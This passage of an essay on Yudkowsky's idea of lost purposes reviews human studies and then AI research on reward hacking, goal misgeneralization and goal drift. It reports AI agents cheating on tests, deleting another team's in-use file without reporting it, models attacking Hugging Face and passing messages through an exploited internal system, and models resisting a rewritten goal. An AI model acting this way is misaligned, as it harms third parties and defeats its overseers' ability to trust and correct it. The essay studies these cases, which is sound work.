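This plan had only two steps and lasted a few minutes, and the students knew all of it, yet a good number of them still chose by points. They lost only a minute and a choice of flavor, however. The experimenters had also invented the points, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about plans that people devise themselves.

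A later experiment comes closer to that claim, because the participants decided for themselves how much to earn. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2013) had people listen to pleasant piano music, which they could interrupt with bursts of a noise like sawing wood to earn chocolates. They could eat their chocolates afterwards but not take any home, so they had no reason to earn more than they could eat. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), people who needed only 20 bursts for each chocolate earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, so they endured well over half of the noise for chocolate they didn't eat. Those who needed 120 bursts earned 2.5 and didn't earn too many in this way. People seem to have worked until they were tired of it, without asking when they would have enough.

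In a second experiment the reward was jokes, which all had to appear on the screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number to earn averaged 6.6. People who went straight to work earned 11.3, while those who were first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier at the end. So, unlike Mill's misers, the first group had made a mistake, and this reminder mostly corrected it, which is encouraging for Yudkowsky's habit of asking what each step is for. Hsee says only that the same thing may happen in real life, where people also have good reasons to earn more than they need today.

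Pay can lead people to confuse a measure with what it measures, even when their job is to keep the two distinct. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, studied managers whose company turns its strategy into performance measures. A firm that wants loyal customers, for example, might count repeat orders. Managers sometimes then act as though the measure *were* the strategy, which the researchers call surrogation. They attribute it to people's tendency to replace a hard question ("are our customers loyal?") with an easier one ("are repeat orders up?") without noticing the switch. In two experiments, they found more surrogation when pay was based on a single measure of a strategy than when it was based on several.

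This complicates the sorting of examples into ends that people forgot, never learned, or knew but weren't paid to pursue. The door-opener knew at first that doors aren't chocolate. If pay also encourages surrogation, a few years of it might leave the door-opener believing that the job is about opening doors. Paying for two or three different measures may then remind people that none of them is the goal, as well as making cheating harder.

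People can lose a purpose even when no one is paying them. *Subsuming Purpose, Part II*, a LessWrong post, describes a strategy-game player who only wanted to improve the cities they owned. Some city was always too exposed to improve reliably, so they kept dealing with the threat and ended up conquering the entire map. In the player's words, "I achieved the game's victory conditions, yes, but failed my own." The player had made the whole plan alone and had a reason for each step.

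The second premise therefore needs revising. A single mind can keep track of its purposes if it stops to ask about them, but often it doesn't. An organization still has the worse problem, because even an employee who asks may have no power to change what the organization does.

### Reasons to hold on

Somebody who stopped at every step to ask whether the plan still made sense would probably get very little done. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that people stick to the goals they have chosen even when better ones turn up. In one experiment it describes, adults and children who learned what a goal would cost only after choosing it tended to stay with it, although they had not yet spent anything. That is hard to explain by the sunk-cost fallacy, the usual explanation, in which people persist because they can't bear to write off what they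 have already spent.

Holton and colleagues think this stubbornness can be useful. If you decide in the morning to make lasagne, you can ignore every other recipe for the rest of the day and concentrate on finding the ingredients. You are less likely to give in to the takeaway you pass on the way home. If you have asked your housemate to pick up the pasta sheets, they can rely on you to stick to the plan. The goal also motivates you in itself, which matters when the real reason for doing something is too distant or vague to get you moving.

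They illustrate this last benefit with an idea from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People take up a game of football to get exercise or see their friends, but once it starts they want to win. Nobody could decide where to kick the ball by working out what would be best for their health. During the game, trying to win has to become an end in itself, and a player who kept thinking about the original purpose would play worse and probably enjoy it less. Holton and colleagues acknowledge that people may also carry on with an activity when it no longer serves the values that made them start, as when runners finish a race despite a bad injury.

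One experiment in the review suggests how to get the benefits without the drawbacks. Participants worked toward a goal they had chosen while receiving information about its value and the value of the alternatives. As they went on, they paid less and less attention to the alternatives, even when they should have switched, but they still noticed when their own goal lost value. A shopper like this, driving to buy chocolate, would ignore a sale on ice cream but turn back on hearing that the earthquake had destroyed the chocolate. It seems about right to me to ignore alternatives as long as you still notice news about the goal you already have.

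Stubbornness stops being defensible when that news can't get through, or when it gets through and changes nothing.

Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, took the idea further in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014). He argued that people work better at what they want for its own sake than at what they want for the sake of something else. So if you need to be good at a task, it can help to make yourself want it as an end. He called such tricks dark because they look irrational and involve some deliberate inconsistency. But the trick is safe only while some part of you remembers why you adopted the goal and could still give it up. If it works completely, you become like Mill's miser and no longer want to give the goal up.

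Customs raise a different difficulty, because perhaps nobody ever knew the reason for them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon live on, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it for two more days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but leave enough poison to do harm over years. A cook who dropped every step she couldn't explain would save hours of work every day and slowly poison her family. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem there.

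Strictly speaking, the manioc custom isn't a lost purpose, since it still serves its end and only the explanation is missing. But the cook can't tell a step that prevents poisoning from one that does nothing. One commenter made a similar case for the classmates who recited prayers they didn't understand, suggesting that they may have thought it made little sense but trusted the adults, as most of us trust a light switch without knowing much about electricity.

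How much trust a custom deserves depends on its history. If people have kept to it for centuries, in conditions much like today's, and those who dropped it tended to suffer, its survival is some evidence that it works. A federal testing law that Yudkowsky complained about was less than six years old at the time and had no such record. A practice that worked before can also fail when people copy it in new circumstances. Another commenter gave the example of the French army at Poitiers in 1356. Ten years earlier, the English had fought on foot at Crécy and won. Most of the French fought on foot at Poitiers, but they lost the battle and the English captured their king. The commenter thought the French had copied the tactic without understanding why it had suited the ground at Crécy.

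Yudkowsky is right that you should look for the reason behind a rule. But failing to find one is weak grounds for dropping the rule if it is old and the harm from dropping it would be slow to appear.

### The trouble with abhorrence

Someone who accepts all of these exceptions still needs a way to notice purposes that really are lost. Yudkowsky credits his ability to notice them to an exceptionally strong abhorrence of them, and hopes that others can learn it. A July 2011 post on LessWrong argued that abhorrence is the wrong thing to teach. If noticing a lost purpose always feels bad, you gradually learn not to notice, except where it is painfully obvious. Similarly, people who are ashamed of their ignorance tend to avoid finding out what they don't know. Curiosity is a better remedy for ignorance because it is pleasant. The post raised the possibility that some similar feeling could help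 with lost purposes, so that people would expect to find them in any complicated plan, as an experienced programmer expects bugs, and would enjoy fixing them.

The post includes no experiments, and Yudkowsky himself looks like a counterexample, since abhorring lost purposes doesn't seem to have stopped him from noticing them. But he may be unusual, and he was writing mostly about other people's lost purposes, which are less painful to notice than your own. A commenter suggested that the feeling Yudkowsky was looking for might be the pleasure of being efficient, then worried that this was only flow. Flow is the absorption people feel when a task is going well, and they can feel it even if the task serves none of their purposes.

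## What the idea shows about AI systems

Yudkowsky worried about lost purposes in machines before he wrote about them in schools. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an attempt to design an AI that benefits people, describes several ways such a design could fail, including the subgoal stomp, where a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve. In his example, somebody asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process.

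If the AI was friendly to begin with, it took on the problem only because somebody asked, and finding a proof is pointless if it has killed the people who asked for it. Yudkowsky compares the mistake to putting your shoes on before your socks.

He saw two ways for it to happen. The AI may not look far enough ahead, because it lacks knowledge or spends too little effort checking the consequences. This didn't worry Yudkowsky much. The AI could use a crude check, such as how many grams of matter a plan affects, to decide when to think harder, and an AI clever enough to convert the solar system should also notice that doing so is unfriendly. He also expected many smaller mistakes of this kind to appear in the laboratory first, so the catastrophe wouldn't be a surprise.

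The other way is for the designer to make solving the Riemann hypothesis the AI's final goal. The designer wants the proof as a means to something else and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it, but the AI's goal includes neither the further purpose nor the limit. Yudkowsky calls this a "lossy transmission". In this case the AI never had the designer's purpose, so it can't be said to have lost it.

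*Lost Purposes* describes people who make wishes to an imagined AI, as if to a genie. They may patch their wishes with care but don't ask whether the genie would judge the wishes as they do. Suppose somebody wishes for as many smiles as possible. The wish seems good because people who smile are usually happy, but an AI that has only the wish might cover the planet with tiny smiling faces. If a patch rules out drawings, the AI could still paralyse people's faces into smiles. The essay calls bureaucrats "untrustworthy genies" because they, too, don't share the values of whoever instructs them.

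The idea could apply to AI systems in three ways, and the evidence for each is different. Designers may specify a proxy for the goal they want. Training may instill a proxy even if the designers specified the right goal. An agent with the right goal may, in the middle of a task, keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves that goal.

### Proxies that designers specify

Hardly anyone disputes that designers specify proxies for what they want. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for MIRI, Rogero (2026) points out that developers train models on user ratings instead of helpfulness, and on passing tests instead of working code. This leads to reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task as intended. In an early example, a simulated boat went round in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race.

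Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. All developers have to train on proxies of some kind, so a spread this wide suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable, at least in tasks like these.

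It is less clear whether these results show lost purposes, because Gray Swan counts several kinds of behavior as cheating. An agent that tampers with its scorer has gamed a measure, much like the Soviet factory that reported cut leather as shoes. But in another scenario, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers keep files for building software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent did free the space, so it hadn't faked the result. Its deletion was a small subgoal stomp, because people clear a shared cache so that everybody can go on working, and deleting a file still in use defeated that purpose.

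The deletion would count as a lost purpose if the agent could have found out that it defeated the point of the task, and went ahead anyway. One test is to tell an agent what its task is for and see whether its behavior changes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried something similar in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results. With the original instructions, a model cheated in 80% of runs. When METR added that researchers would use the work to fight Alzheimer's disease, and that the model should therefore not take shortcuts, the rate fell only to 70%. When METR asked the model to use methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%.

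So explaining the purpose made little difference. The model resembles the door-opener who has heard about the earthquake but is still paid for each door opened. Some models' written reasoning supports this comparison, since it includes explicit plans to fool the tests. Most reward hacking is better described as gaming a measure than as losing a purpose. If a purpose has been lost, the loss belongs to the whole arrangement of designer, test and model.

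The small laboratory mistakes that Yudkowsky expected in 2001 have also happened, though some of them weren't small. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them. This has the structure of the Riemann scenario, with a test answer as the goal and outsiders harmed in pursuit of it. Before the attack, the models had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other. Rogero writes that OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. OpenAI patched the flaws and continued training, and the models soon found another way in.

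Yudkowsky was right that errors would show up before a catastrophe, but too confident that people would see them in time. He also expected such mistakes to become much rarer as AI became more intelligent. The evidence on reward hacking is mixed. More capable models cheat more on some benchmarks and less on at least one, with exceptions for particular developers. The cheating has certainly become more sophisticated.

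### Proxies that training instills

A designer could specify exactly the right goal and still end up with a system that pursues a different one. The usual argument for this is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced people who want food, sex and status, and who use contraception. One commenter on *Lost Purposes* gave runaway sexual selection as an example of a lost purpose that needed no human organization. In runaway sexual selection, finding a good mate takes up so many resources that survival and reproduction suffer.

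That is a loose way of speaking, because evolution isn't an agent and has no purposes to lose, and people never had the aim of spreading their genes. The closest match in the essay, if there is one, is the child with the Hebrew prayer, who learned the means without learning the end.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) turned the analogy into a theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training selects a system for how it behaves on the training data, so if two goals lead to the same behavior there, training may produce either. They also argued that training might favor the wrong goal because it takes less computation to pursue. A baby who stubs its toe would need a great deal of calculation to work out the effect on its genetic fitness, but it feels pain immediately. This is close to Yudkowsky's account of instrumental values as an aid to computing plans, except that here the system learns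 only the shortcut and not the goal it serves.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped skilfully over the obstacles, ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But going right had led to the coin in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

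This is goal misgeneralization. It differs from reward hacking because the agent's score falls too. The researchers could largely fix it by including some training levels with the coin in other places, but they would need to know beforehand which two things coincide in training. In medicine, researchers found that models trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays had partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia. The models performed much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

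In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to support a much stronger conclusion. A taste for sugar once led people to energy-rich food, and people now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody who knew only what evolution was selecting for could have predicted sucralose. They argue that AI companies similarly cannot foresee what their systems will want once those systems can reshape their surroundings.

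Quintin Pope had already criticized this use of evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution acts on genes, which set up the brain's learning machinery and some basic rewards, and people then learn most of what they want during their lives. Someone who grows up with sweets learns to want them by eating them. On this view, modern people are new minds that the same machinery has trained on different experiences, rather than ancient minds that went wrong in a new environment. AI developers train behavior directly, and can check it and train again, so Pope thinks we can learn little from evolution about how their systems will turn out.

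Pope's criticism weakens the analogy with evolution as a forecast of how far an AI's goals will stray. It doesn't affect the CoinRun result, in which a single trained network pursued the wrong goal in a new situation. The claim that training can instill a proxy goal therefore doesn't depend on the analogy, and newer evidence from large models also supports it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model o3 different beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded, and tested what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so as training went on, even though the grader was only meant to stand in for what people wanted.

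A less serious example comes from OpenAI's attempt to give its models a "Nerdy" personality. The reward for this personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins far too often. The mentions were useful only as a sign of a playful style, but they spread to answers that didn't have that style.

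What a model learns from cheating seems to depend partly on what the cheating means in context. Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. One remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for ignoring them. Rogero notes that researchers don't really understand why this remedy works and that it has gaps.

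### Subgoals that outlive their use

Both kinds of proxy differ slightly from the mistake of the shopper who keeps opening the car door after the chocolate has gone. That shopper starts with the right goal, adopts a means to it, and carries on with the means once it no longer helps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment, described in *Technical Report*, to see whether language models do the same. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", where an AI adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one.

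They put four models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The final goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but the instructions told the agent to pursue profit first, as a step toward that goal, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to look up the fund's size, notice that it had reached the target, and go back to cutting emissions. The instructions also told it to sell its high-emission stocks at that point. The researchers then watched the next ten trading quarters.

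They measured goal drift in two ways, each scored from 0 to 1 against an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. Drift through action means putting too little of the budget into low-emission companies. If the comparison agent invests 80% of its budget in them and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction means failing to sell the polluting stocks left over from the first phase.

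All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

When the experiment also included emails and news stories urging the fund to pursue profit, GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal at the end. This is closer to forgetting a purpose than any of the human examples in *Lost Purposes*.

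But GPT-4o mini may not have come to value profit. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long, meaningless message and mostly found much less drift, so the length of the history alone didn't explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their own behavior in the history, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

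Yudkowsky had imagined an error like this in 2001. For eight weeks, a programmer asks an AI the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. When the programmer then asks at 7:13, the AI answers "Six-thirteen" out of habit. Yudkowsky thought an AI would try to prevent such habits because they are mistakes by its own standards.

Newer models mostly resist this drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure from emails and news alone, the newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 quarters. When they had to pursue a temporary goal first, they recognized when to switch back, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably afterwards. The models had more trouble when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its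 goal, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version, which combined such a handover with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal within ten quarters.

Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks bought for the old goal. Unclear instructions explain some of this. GPT-5-mini struggled until the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held, then did consistently well. But the other models kept the old stocks even with the same clear prompt.

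The essay's swordsman was also vulnerable because he inherited a plan from others. Agents that work together may be especially vulnerable in this way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

That might only mean that the agents had learned what gets rewarded, but incentives don't explain as easily why most of them also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". The habit also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Reward hacking can apparently start as a way to game a measure and become something like a custom, which agents keep up even when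 they have reason to think it fails.

### Would a capable agent lose its goals?

Decision theory suggests that this problem should disappear as agents improve. Suppose an agent wants chocolate but could turn into one that wants open car doors. After the change, it would open doors and fetch less chocolate. That outcome is bad by the agent's present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. A more capable agent should be better at preventing it.

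The argument requires an agent that keeps its final goals separate from its plans and can check one against the other. Yudkowsky had such a design in mind in 2001, so he could call a subgoal stomp a "syntax error". He also suggested that an AI could find outdated subgoals by tracing each one back to its final goal. But developers don't build language models that way. Training adjusts a whole network until it behaves well, which doesn't guarantee that the network contains a list of goals with each habit linked to the goal it serves. The models that named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks don't seem to have that structure.

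The objection may still grow stronger over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than GPT-4o mini, and newer models withstood the outside pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift from its goal, though some still drifted after being given a temporary goal. But even a stronger objection would answer only the worry that an AI will cling to subgoals. An agent that protects its final goals will protect them even when they are proxies that its designer specified or its training instilled, and it will then resist correction. Yudkowsky's 2001 list of subgoals that an AI should avoid includes preserving its current final goals.

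A commenter under *Lost Purposes* argued that abhorring lost purposes is itself the danger. The commenter thought humans don't destroy the world because they have no single ultimate goal that they try to make everything else fit, and that people fear AI because they imagine it would have one. On this view, Yudkowsky expects AI to pursue its goals fanatically because he pursues his own that way. The commenter wrote that the post "kind of suggests that Eliezer is an Unfriendly AI", and expected AI to be more like normal people, who don't abhor lost purposes.

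This point has some merit. The AI in the Riemann scenario is dangerous because it never drifts from its goal, at least if a designer has made the proof its final goal. Menon and colleagues make the related point that current agents could do less harm through deception because they can't stick to a goal over long periods. They worry that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

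But an AI that is weakly committed to its purposes will also be weakly committed to the ones that keep people safe. The agent that deleted another team's file did damage without a fanatical goal. Weak commitment also lets anyone who supplies material in the system's context, including other agents, steer it, and it doesn't reliably make an agent easier to correct. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT models, which had held most firmly to their goals in the other tests, switched immediately.
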